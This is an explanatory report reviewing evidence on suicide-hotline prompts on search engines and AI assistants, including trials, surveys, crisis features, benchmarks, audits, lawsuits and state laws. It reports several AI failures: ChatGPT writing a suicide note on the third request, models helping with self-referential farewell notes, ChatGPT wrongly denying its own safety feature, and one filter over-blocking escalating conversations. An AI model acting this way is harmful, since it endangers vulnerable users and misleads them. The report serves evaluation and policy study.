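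The researchers had planned two checks for this. When they counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91). People with such serious injuries usually reach a hospital whatever they think of their coach, so this result suggests a real increase, though the estimate is imprecise. When the researchers added injuries and poisonings that doctors had not originally recorded as self-harm, the ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). Better detection could explain part of the difference, but accidents among the added injuries would also have diluted a real effect.

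In both programmes, self-harm was most common among people who took part for less than three months and least common among those who declined the offer. The researchers suggest that some patients were dissatisfied with such limited help and became "more discouraged" (quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*). This is plausible, but people who soon quit a programme may have been in a worse state when they started. Care management showed the same pattern without a clear overall increase in self-harm. The offers also do not seem to have displaced other treatment, since patients in all three groups used other mental health services about equally.

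Sorting people by whether they accept an offer can be misleading, as the trial's safety monitoring shows. An ethics board required the interim safety checks to exclude patients who actively refused a programme. Refusers turned out to be at low risk, and the usual-care group had no refusers to exclude, so the rule made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. Simon and Shortreed (2021) report in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* that the spring 2019 check raised an alarm, which disappeared when programmers put the refusers back in. The final analysis included everyone and still found the increase. A company would introduce the same bias if it left users who dismissed its banner out of its analysis.

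### What the trial implies for a banner

The 29 percent figure does not apply to banners. A banner lasts seconds and offers a conversation with a person, whereas the skills programme taught exercises and sent messages for up to a year. Its patients were already in contact with a clinic, and all had access to specialist mental health care, according to SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*. The mini-courses Koko offered on Tumblr are a closer parallel, but the study of them could not have detected harm to people who gave up partway.

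The trial does undermine the assumption that a light-touch offer must be safe. The researchers had good reasons to expect a benefit, because more intensive versions of both programmes had worked with a few hundred motivated volunteers. Afterwards, Simon and Shortreed asked, "Did we skip a step?" Advocates of banners skip at least as much when they conclude, from callers who found a conversation helpful, that showing the number to millions of people is harmless. Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that nobody can know how a patient is receiving a message without real-time feedback. A search engine gets little feedback on its banner beyond clicks.

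Care management was also a low-intensity programme, and it caused no clear harm. Such programmes may therefore be safe, but their safety needs to be checked. Simon and colleagues also say that their findings are not an argument against identifying people at risk. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggest that the problem may have been how the health systems delivered the programmes, rather than the therapies behind them.

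A trial would have to be very large to test whether a banner does the same kind of harm. Simon and colleagues needed about 12,400 unusually high-risk patients in two groups to detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points. Detecting a difference a tenth as large would take about a hundred times as many people, or more than 1.2 million.

### Experiments with billboards

Short public messages about suicide can also have unwanted effects on attitudes. Klimes-Dougan, Lee and Houri (2009), in *Suicide prevention with adolescents*, randomly assigned 426 adolescents to see a simulated suicide-prevention billboard, a 30-second television advertisement or no message. Those who saw the billboard viewed seeking help less favourably and approved of more unhealthy ways of coping. The results were most worrying for adolescents who had depressive or suicidal symptoms.

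*Suicide prevention public service announcements* (2010), an experiment with 279 young adults, largely replicated these findings. *Attitudes and Perceptions of Suicide and Suicide Prevention Messages for Asian Americans* found that people at high risk who saw the billboard tended to overestimate how common suicidal thoughts are. Overestimating this could be dangerous if it makes suicide seem a more normal response to distress.

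The billboard's wording may have been at fault. *Suicide Prevention Public Service Announcements Impact Help-Seeking Attitudes* (Klimes-Dougan, Wright and Klingbeil, 2016) compared the original, "Prevent suicide. Treat depression.", with a version that read "Stop depression from taking another life." Both told viewers to see a doctor, and students looked at one or the other for five seconds. On a scale from 0 to 4, attitudes to seeking help averaged 2.64 with the original wording and 2.81 with the new one, close to the 2.83 for the television advertisement. The billboards did not differ in their effect on unhealthy coping. People with a history of depression or a suicide attempt responded no worse than others to any of the messages, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

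These are measured effects, but only on attitudes. The help-seeking questions in the 2016 experiment were about what students would do about a suicidal friend, and only one of the five mentioned a hotline. The analysis also had no group without a message, so it cannot show whether the more effective billboard was better than no billboard. Some of the 2016 participants also seem to come from the 2010 experiment, so the two experiments are not fully independent.

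Unlike these billboards, a banner offers immediate help, and it reaches people who have just searched about suicide. The students were in a classroom and had shown no sign of looking for help. Still, the experiments are a reason to test whether a banner's wording has unwanted effects, as well as whether people click on it.

A message can also fail without doing harm. *Suicide Prevention Public Service Announcements: Recall Biases Associated With Increased Risk for Suicide* reports a later experiment with 140 young adults, in which participants described a billboard from memory about 15 minutes after seeing it. Those at high risk of suicide were less likely than the others to mention the part about getting help.

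### Whether asking about suicide increases the risk

Research on screening has generally found that asking people about suicidal thoughts does not make those thoughts more likely, despite a common worry that mentioning suicide could put the idea into someone's head. Clinicians therefore learn to ask directly.

Results from the care-management group in the trial by Simon and colleagues are consistent with that view. Staff used a structured set of questions about suicide at every contact, and self-harm did not rise significantly. This is weak evidence on its own, since more than two thirds of the group never took part and the confidence interval includes increases of up to 37 percent. The usual-care patients had also answered a question about suicidal thoughts before the trial began, so the trial compared asking often with asking less often.

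Research showing that asking about suicide is safe addresses only one objection to prompts. A clinician who asks listens to the answer and can respond, whereas a banner leaves the person to decide what to do. People who see a banner could therefore feel dismissed or frightened in ways that this research would not detect.

### Fear of what happens after a call

Many Americans are wary of 988, the crisis line that prompts recommend. Ueda, Heflin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, surveyed 1,894 adults aged 18 to 50. After reading basic information about 988, 71.5 percent were willing to use it, but 87.1 percent had at least one concern, commonly police involvement, forced hospitalisation or fees. People with suicidal thoughts were much less willing than others to use 988.

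People's stated willingness to use a crisis line is an imperfect guide to whether they will use it. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 22 percent of people in serious distress said they were very likely to use 988 in a future crisis, compared with 26 percent of people without distress. But 6 percent of those in serious distress had already used it for themselves, compared with 0.2 percent of those without distress.

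Such surveys record dislike and fear, which do not by themselves establish harm. A person who sees the number, worries about the police and does not call may be no worse off than if they had not seen the prompt. The prompt does harm only if it adds to the fear or keeps the person from seeking other help. To show that, a survey would need to compare people who saw a prompt with people who did not.

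The fear has some basis, because centres in the 988 network must send emergency services, even if the caller objects, when they judge the caller to be at imminent risk and cannot resolve the danger in a less intrusive way. *The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) argues that these interventions can lead to police violence, forced hospitalisation and lasting distrust. The report draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through a mental health crisis. It was published and partly funded by Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline that opposes the practice. The report can describe what such interventions are like, but it cannot establish how often they do harm, because the sample is small and was collected by an organisation campaigning for change.

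Leigh and colleagues repeatedly asked for the number of interventions without consent, with little success. The only public figure they found for the whole network was that fewer than 2 percent of calls involve emergency services. Counsellors' reports from before 988 suggest a rate of about 1 percent for suicide calls. At that rate, the 80,000 additional contacts a year in the low case of the earlier estimate would lead to 800 dispatches a year. Some of those would save a life and others might leave a person determined never to call again, but the proportions are unknown.

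Leigh and colleagues object that 988 advertises itself as confidential without mentioning that police may come. A prompt that repeats this promise could mislead people, but mentioning the police could frighten off callers who face almost no chance of a police visit. Explaining who would come may help. Among 250 Californians whom Aubel and colleagues asked about their reasons for contacting 988, 71 percent said it was very important that mental health professionals would be sent if someone was at imminent risk.

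### Feeling dismissed and hiding suicidal thoughts

Interviews provide the main evidence that an offer of help can feel like a rejection. *Online help for people with suicidal thoughts provided by charities and healthcare organisations* draws on interviews with people who had gone online while suicidal. Many found the official websites impersonal and corporate, especially those that emphasised fundraising. One compared a site to a shop window. Another, who had wanted comfort and understanding, said the information should not read like a train timetable. Bojanić and colleagues add that such help sometimes left users feeling hopeless.

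These participants were criticising websites, not the banners that lead to them, and their accounts cannot show whether a disappointing page changed what anyone did next. But their disappointment resembles the discouragement that Simon and colleagues suspected in their trial. The complaint may be stronger when a chatbot suddenly gives out a number after someone has been confiding in it, as some users report.

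People may also stop telling a system the truth if they know it is monitoring them. *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* asked 59 people who had attempted suicide about using search histories to detect risk. Although 68 percent thought it could be useful, 58 percent worried about accuracy, particularly false alarms, and 32 percent about privacy. One participant did not want a SWAT team at the door, and another said that when companies overreact, "it makes people want to shut people out".

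The participants gave opinions about a possible system that could do more than show a banner, so their answers do not measure concealment. Search records also provide limited evidence of it. Cheng and Yom-Tov detected no change in later suicide searches after a banner, but anyone who switched devices to avoid being noticed would have disappeared from their data.

### Ignored prompts and complacent companies

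The evidence that people stop noticing repeated prompts comes from Pornhub, where users responded less and less to the warning chatbot. Among hotline prompts, the risk of this is probably greatest on AI assistants with many false alarms. A novelist who has dismissed a banner 20 times while writing a book may dismiss it again during a crisis of her own. No study seems to have followed people long enough to test whether this happens.

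Whether a banner makes a company complacent is even harder to measure, because no one can observe what the company would have done without it. A banner does not guarantee that the rest of the page is safe. Bing already had one in the United States when Borge and colleagues found many harmful pages among its results. Ofcom's rules list crisis information as one measure among several, which reduces the temptation to stop at the banner. California's requirement to report the number of referral notices may increase that temptation.

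## What AI assistants do when a user is in crisis

A search engine can show a hotline number above its results, but an AI assistant also writes a reply. The company behind it can add a panel of helplines, move the conversation to a different model or alert another person. Researchers have tested, mostly with simulated users, how reliably assistants refer users to help. None of the tests measured whether a referral made anyone safer.

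### Panels, one-tap calls and routing

ChatGPT refers users to crisis lines in its replies and sometimes in a separate panel. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that the panel, with a message such as "Help is available", may appear when the company's systems detect possible distress from what a user types or from a page the user visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The panel offers local helplines that the user can reach with one click.

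OpenAI gets these listings from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services. Anthropic also uses ThroughLine for the banner in Claude, so users of the two assistants may well see the same helplines.

Anthropic shows Claude's crisis banner to users who seem suicidal, users who ask how to help someone else, and users working on fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. Some of the banner's apparent false alarms are therefore deliberate, though the hotline number, which may be useful to a worried parent, probably won't be useful to a novelist.

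Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through suicidal thoughts. This could suit the many people who don't want to talk to a crisis line. The company wrote its guidance on crisis support with ThroughLine and with Koko, whose app hosted the trial of barrier-reduction messages.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that users could call or text 988 directly from Claude. Claude maintained its crisis response when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Google's one-touch card for Gemini serves a similar purpose. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced a pop-up in October 2024 that pointed users to the Lifeline after certain phrases.

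In September 2025, OpenAI also began switching some conversations that show signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

OpenAI says plainly on its help page that crisis lines help, and adds that research shows they significantly reduce distress. Studies without a comparison group don't justify that much confidence.

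### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect acute distress. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced similar alerts for adult users (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user can name one other adult to receive them, and that person has a week to accept the invitation.

If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers reads the exchange. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message saying that suicide came up and encouraging them to check in. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. It does not share transcripts. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns users not to treat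 the feature as an emergency service.

This goes further than a phone number because someone may get in touch even if the user does nothing. But it works only for people who have set it up, and many users may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new ChatGPT account in September and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. The reporter also checked with several existing users, and none had received a notice about it.

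OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress in a typed conversation. It was not yet available in voice conversations. A suggestion at that point may come too late, because the feature does nothing until the other person accepts.

Suicide prevention specialists had mixed views of the feature. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a prevention nonprofit, said members of its peer support groups had asked for a contact they could choose in advance, while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, said people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may be unwilling to name anyone, so the feature could miss the most isolated users. The warning that a reviewer may read the conversation could also lead some people to stop confiding in the chatbot.

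OpenAI said it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR she would prefer AI companies to work with 988 so that a counsellor could join the conversation straight away, which is known as a warm handoff.

### How many users show signs of suicidal thinking

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

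NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million users would be 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share has not changed, the number would now be at least 1.5 million people a week.

The estimate could be well off in either direction. OpenAI calls it an initial analysis and acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would account for two thirds of the reported 0.15 percent. OpenAI does not say in the post whether it corrected for this. On the other hand, the figure would leave out people who hide their intentions or only hint at them.

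At this base rate, the hypothetical classifier from the earlier example would have a positive predictive value of about 12 percent, so roughly seven of every eight hotline prompts would go to someone who had not shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how often its panel appears or how many people use it, but OpenAI has published figures on the quality of ChatGPT's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grading rated 91 percent of the updated GPT-5's replies as fully compliant with its guidelines, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies to similar conversations found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

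These figures measure how well the replies match the company's idea of a good answer. Clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a different panel could have set a noticeably different standard.

### A test of 25 models

A widely reported test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), found that assistants often recognise a crisis but leave out part of the response that clinicians wanted. It ran 25 models through 718 simulated conversations in English. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and edited a checklist, typically of about ten items, for judging the assistant's reply.

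The researchers used three AI models to judge whether each reply met each item and took the majority verdict. They compared these verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.73 between the AI panel and individual clinicians, and was 0.64 between the clinicians.

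In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every item about recognising the crisis, its reply missed at least one item about resources. The missing item might be a particular crisis service or a safety step that the clinician considered necessary. The summary in a TIME article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), overstates this finding by saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

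Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses. In 94.5 percent, the model had offered some route to human help during the conversation, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5 percent offered no route at all. For every 1,000 conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, the expected number with no referral of any kind is therefore:

1,000 × 0.353 × 0.055 = 19

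A failure rate of about 2 percent is still serious for a system with hundreds of millions of users, but it is much lower than 35 percent.

The calculation leaves out conversations in which the model did not fully recognise the crisis. Judging from the study's counts, these made up about a third of the total, and referrals may well have been rarer in them. After recognising a crisis, the strongest model missed a resource item in 15.9 percent of conversations and the weakest in 69.6 percent.

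A stricter scoring rule also contributed to the 35.3 percent. The judges credited only the final reply, so a model that gave a hotline number early in a conversation had to repeat it to get credit. In 21 percent of the incomplete multi-turn conversations, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable, because repeating a number in every message could easily annoy a user who has already seen it.

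Longer replies tended to score higher because they had room to satisfy more items. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and the model fell from first place to seventh after a simple adjustment for length. A person in acute distress may not want to read 747 words. Rein and colleagues also acknowledge that their score is only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

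The median model met 94.5 percent of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 46.0 percent of those for de-escalation. A test that checked only for harmful content would have missed that weakness. It would also have passed a model whose filter blocked the reply in 34.2 percent of conversations with an escalating pattern, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide.

The omissions do not seem to reflect a lack of ability. The researchers later showed 22 of the models their own reply beside one that met a checklist item they had missed. In cases accounting for 85 percent of the lost score, the model did not choose the other reply as the better message, even though it could tell which reply met the item once it saw the item's wording. The experiment does not show whether the models have poor judgement about what a person in crisis needs or the clinicians' checklists included items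 that some situations did not require.

### Testing the model and testing the app

Rein and colleagues tested models without the surrounding app, so their results do not include the resource banners that a ChatGPT or Claude user might see. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their consumer apps with the API, the connection through which developers build a model into other software. Apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer than the API.

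The banner is more important than it may look, because it is the main protection the app adds to the model. Tests through the API can therefore underestimate how often real users see a hotline number, though they give a reasonable idea of the rest of the response.

Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. AI companies supplied anonymised information about real conversations, which made the invented users more realistic. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than earlier models such as GPT-4o did. Transluce has published its transcripts and a template of its agreements with the companies, so outsiders can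 check the work.

The remaining problems often arose when a user presented a crisis as a practical task. Recent models would still help with a story about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and occasionally with a farewell note. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are not good at detecting distress in such requests. A trigger based on explicit statements would probably have the same problem.

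Other tests had similar results. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested models in 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 clinicians, and found that the models generally handled explicit risk better than less obvious cases. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), testers found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but the organisation judged all four unsafe for teenagers across the full range of mental health conditions.

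*What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary on a mental health app's website, describes a study in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 vignettes (short invented cases) that involved suicidal thoughts, or 29 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 58 percent even if the vignettes were a random sample of what users write. The study scored whether the banner appeared, so the chatbot may still have replied helpfully in vignettes without one.

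In the second study, none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. A chatbot can fail such a standard by missing a single element, so some of the 29 may still have given a hotline number. The DistressBench result shows how large the difference between an incomplete response and a missing referral can be.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Simulated users may not write as real ones do. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, an app built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the study was largely an internal evaluation.

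The chatbot Ash is meant to offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier checks for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In the audit, an AI judge assessed each conversation four times and flagged those that might involve either risk. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
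| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The judge flagged more conversations in September partly because one positive reading out of four was enough, whereas in December it took three.

The classifier missed 80 conversations that clinicians considered real cases, but the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of them, which is a good reason to use both. The classifier can also miss private language. One user had explained a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and later messages that used only the code did not trigger the classifier.

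Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or 3 in 800. The 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so no referral was needed. Without them, the rate is 3 in 536, or about 0.6 percent. Clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged, and the rate would be higher if some of those were false alarms.

Clinicians also read 600 random conversations to look for cases the judge had missed. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered resources in all six. The paper concludes that failures probably affect no more than 0.5 percent of all conversations. But nearly all of the 600 involved no risk. For people at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46 percent.

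The audit recorded whether Ash offered resources, which can differ from whether it helped. In one of the three conversations counted as failures, the chatbot talked with a user about an urge to self-harm without giving a hotline number, and the user later left feedback saying that the conversation had made the urge go away. That comment doesn't prove that the chatbot was right to omit the number, and it doesn't show what happened over the following weeks. But the audit would have counted the conversation as a success if the user had received a number and felt no better.

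### Lawsuits and the death of Sophie Rottenberg

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative had long conversations with a chatbot and then died by suicide. According to NPR, the lawsuits allege that the chatbots led to the suicides or supported them.

In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT harmed their son before his death. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Both could be true, since an assistant can give a crisis line's number in one message and a harmful answer in the next. If OpenAI's account is correct, the referrals did not prevent his death, and something else in the conversations could still have contributed to it.

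Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died in February 2025, had used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry. Her death did not lead to a lawsuit, but her mother, Laura Reiley, gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that when Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it called her brave and advised her to talk to a therapist and call 988, though nobody knows whether she called.

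Rottenberg already had a therapist, but her therapist, parents and best friend did not know that she was suicidal. Advice to see a therapist could therefore help only if it also persuaded her to be open with the one she had. Reiley said a human therapist would have assessed the risk and questioned her daughter's thinking. ChatGPT, which had earlier given Rottenberg the hotline number, refused twice to write a suicide note for her but did so the third time.

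Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death. She thinks that without it, the people around her daughter might have learned more about her distress, and her daughter might still be alive. This is plausible, but Rottenberg might also have told nobody. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had continued to work with mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses. The experts Chatterjee interviewed thought general-purpose chatbots had become much safer since then.

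Cases like these can show that a particular failure is possible, and full transcripts reveal problems that a count of referrals would miss. But the cases can't establish how often referrals help or fail, because deaths attract public attention, while a person who called 988 after a chatbot suggested it and recovered usually has no reason to publish the conversation. Nobody can know what the person who died would have done without the chatbot, or with a better one.

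Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. In one survey, more than half of American adults said they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and about 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If people who die by suicide are as likely as other adults to have used a chatbot, more than 24,000 chatbot users die this way each year. Only a tiny and unusual selection of these deaths will reach the courts.

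### Laws that require referrals

According to Moen, three US states had passed laws by October 2026 on how chatbots respond to users in crisis, and two state laws required a crisis protocol.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to AI companions, which are systems designed to simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The law does not require them to report how often they do so.

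California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to refer users in crisis to crisis services and to publish their protocol for handling these cases. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Some general-purpose assistants could arguably fall under it, although people mostly use them for purposes other than companionship.

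From July 2027, California operators must report their number of referral notices to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year and describe their protocols. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and their reports may not include information that identifies users. The office will publish the data, which would be the first regular public figures on how often chatbot prompts appear. The law does not require operators to report how many users needed a referral or contacted the service.

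## What the evidence implies for AI assistants

California's law on companion chatbots assumes that a user in crisis is better off with a referral than without one. No study seems to have tested this by comparing chatbot users who got a referral with similar users who did not, so people on both sides rely on evidence from search engines.

### The argument from banners

Supporters argue that banners help people who search about suicide, and that people who confide in an assistant are similar enough for a hotline number to help them too. Critics argue that banners don't get people to call, so a number in a chat won't either. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, the survey of people who had used AI during a crisis, takes the critics' view, citing Cheng and Yom-Tov as evidence that search-engine referrals do little to increase helpline use. But Cheng and Yom-Tov did not measure calls to helplines,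 and their comparisons were too small to detect a modest effect. The evidence on banners is therefore too weak to settle the question for assistants, even if the two settings are similar.

The analogy itself also has weaknesses, because it assumes that banners and assistants have similar users, reach them at similar moments, show them similar messages and leave them with similar alternatives.

An assistant's users may include many people who have already decided against talking to someone. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 71.3 percent were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4 percent). Only 30.7 percent said they couldn't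 afford professional help. Giving someone a hotline number doesn't address the fear of being a burden. Nobody seems to have asked people who search about suicide the same questions, so we don't know how much the two groups differ.

Hotline prompts also come at a different moment with an assistant than with a search engine. A searcher types a few words and sees the banner at once. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 44 percent of respondents had used the assistant to vent and only 11 percent to look up facts. A user who mentions suicide halfway through venting has given the assistant far more context than a search query would, which should make it easier to give a fitting reply. But a hotline number interrupts the conversation, which can change how the user takes it.

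For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about chatbots that decline to engage with someone seeking mental health support. The participants were users and mental health professionals. One professional said that merely giving a crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". A banner leaves the search results in place, but a reply that contains only a referral replaces the answer the user hoped for. Research on banners is therefore a better guide to the panel beside a chat than to the reply itself. Tang and colleagues drew many of their cases from news stories and Reddit posts, which are mostly about bad experiences, so their study can't show how common this reaction is.

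After ignoring a hotline prompt, a search user can go on to the results, while a chatbot user can keep talking to the chatbot. Continuing that conversation may calm them, harm them or keep them from talking to anyone else. The benefit of a hotline call depends on what the person would have done instead, so it could differ between search engines and chatbots even if their prompts led to the same number of calls.

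The evidence on crisis lines carries over more easily, because the counsellors are the same however a caller found the number.

### A survey of people who used AI in a crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* draws on written accounts from 53 American adults, recruited in May and June 2025 through Mental Health America, a nonprofit. All had used an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, which the paper defines as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning, with or without suicidal thoughts. Respondents wrote about the instance they remembered best. Three researchers classified each account by what set off the crisis, why the person chose AI, what they asked for and what they did next. The research team, which included several Microsoft employees, also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates.

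About 40 percent of respondents had turned to AI after a conflict, a death or another distressing event in a relationship. Only four people described being actively suicidal. The main reasons for choosing AI were fear of being judged (33 percent), having no professional or friend available at the time (32 percent) and not wanting to burden anyone (26 percent). Some of the people who had nobody available at the time did have a regular therapist.

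| What respondents did after the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | 0% |

The researchers count the first three as positive actions. They consider going to sleep less desirable, but still a sign that the danger had eased. They may be right, though some people could have gone to bed exhausted and no safer.

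No respondent reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person was frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

The researchers conclude that such referrals do not lead people to helplines and can make distress worse. The complaint shows that repeated referrals can frustrate a user, but the absence of calls is very weak evidence that referrals don't work. In the 2019 American advertising campaign, about 0.6 percent of displays led to a call. At that rate, 53 people would be expected to make 0.3 calls, so zero is the most likely result even if a chatbot's referral works as well as the advertisement did. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 53 received a referral, and a suicide hotline may not have seemed relevant to the 49 who did not describe being actively suicidal.

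The more encouraging results are no more reliable. Some people who sought professional care might have done so without the chatbot. The survey also seems to have attracted people who like AI, since 79.2 percent were satisfied with the conversation they described.

The researchers argue that an assistant should help people move towards human help. They borrow a model of behaviour change in which people first contemplate a step, then prepare for it and finally take it. Someone who confides in a chatbot is already contemplating help but may not be ready to call a stranger. The assistant could help that person choose someone to contact, work out what to say and practise saying it. The researchers would keep referrals as one option and acknowledge that a gradual approach may not suit someone who needs help immediately. Their proposal is plausible, but they did not test whether this preparation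 leads more people to contact anyone.

### What people say they want

Many people would not choose a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) questioned 58 people with significant depression or anxiety. The participants were less inclined to seek help for suicidal thoughts from chatbots than from friends, family or professionals. Participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of chatbot users with mental health disorders, also said that an acute crisis required a human. But people may act differently when a crisis comes at night and nobody else is awake.

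Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a person who discloses suicidal thoughts. Acknowledging the person and then showing standard crisis resources came first, ahead of showing the resources immediately. Participants were split on connecting the person to a human at once, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last.

Participants who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the three replies that led with resources or a human an average of 1.30 places above the three that put more conversation first. Among participants with at least two signs of risk, the gap was only 0.07 places. Varadarajan and colleagues write that the people who may most need to be connected to help are the least inclined to want it. But a gap near zero means this group had no overall preference, not that it opposed referrals. Participants were also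 judging which reply was most appropriate for someone else, so their answers don't show what they would accept themselves or what would keep them safe.

Participants also reported what they had done after talking to AI. Those whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). Such suggestions may work better, or chatbots may tend to suggest a friend to users who have mentioned one and who were more likely to contact a friend anyway.

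### When the user refuses

An assistant, unlike a banner, can respond when a person turns down its advice. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested how 17 chatbots do this in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral, up to ten times.

Nearly all first replies (99.7 percent) included a referral, but the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after it was refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every case the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

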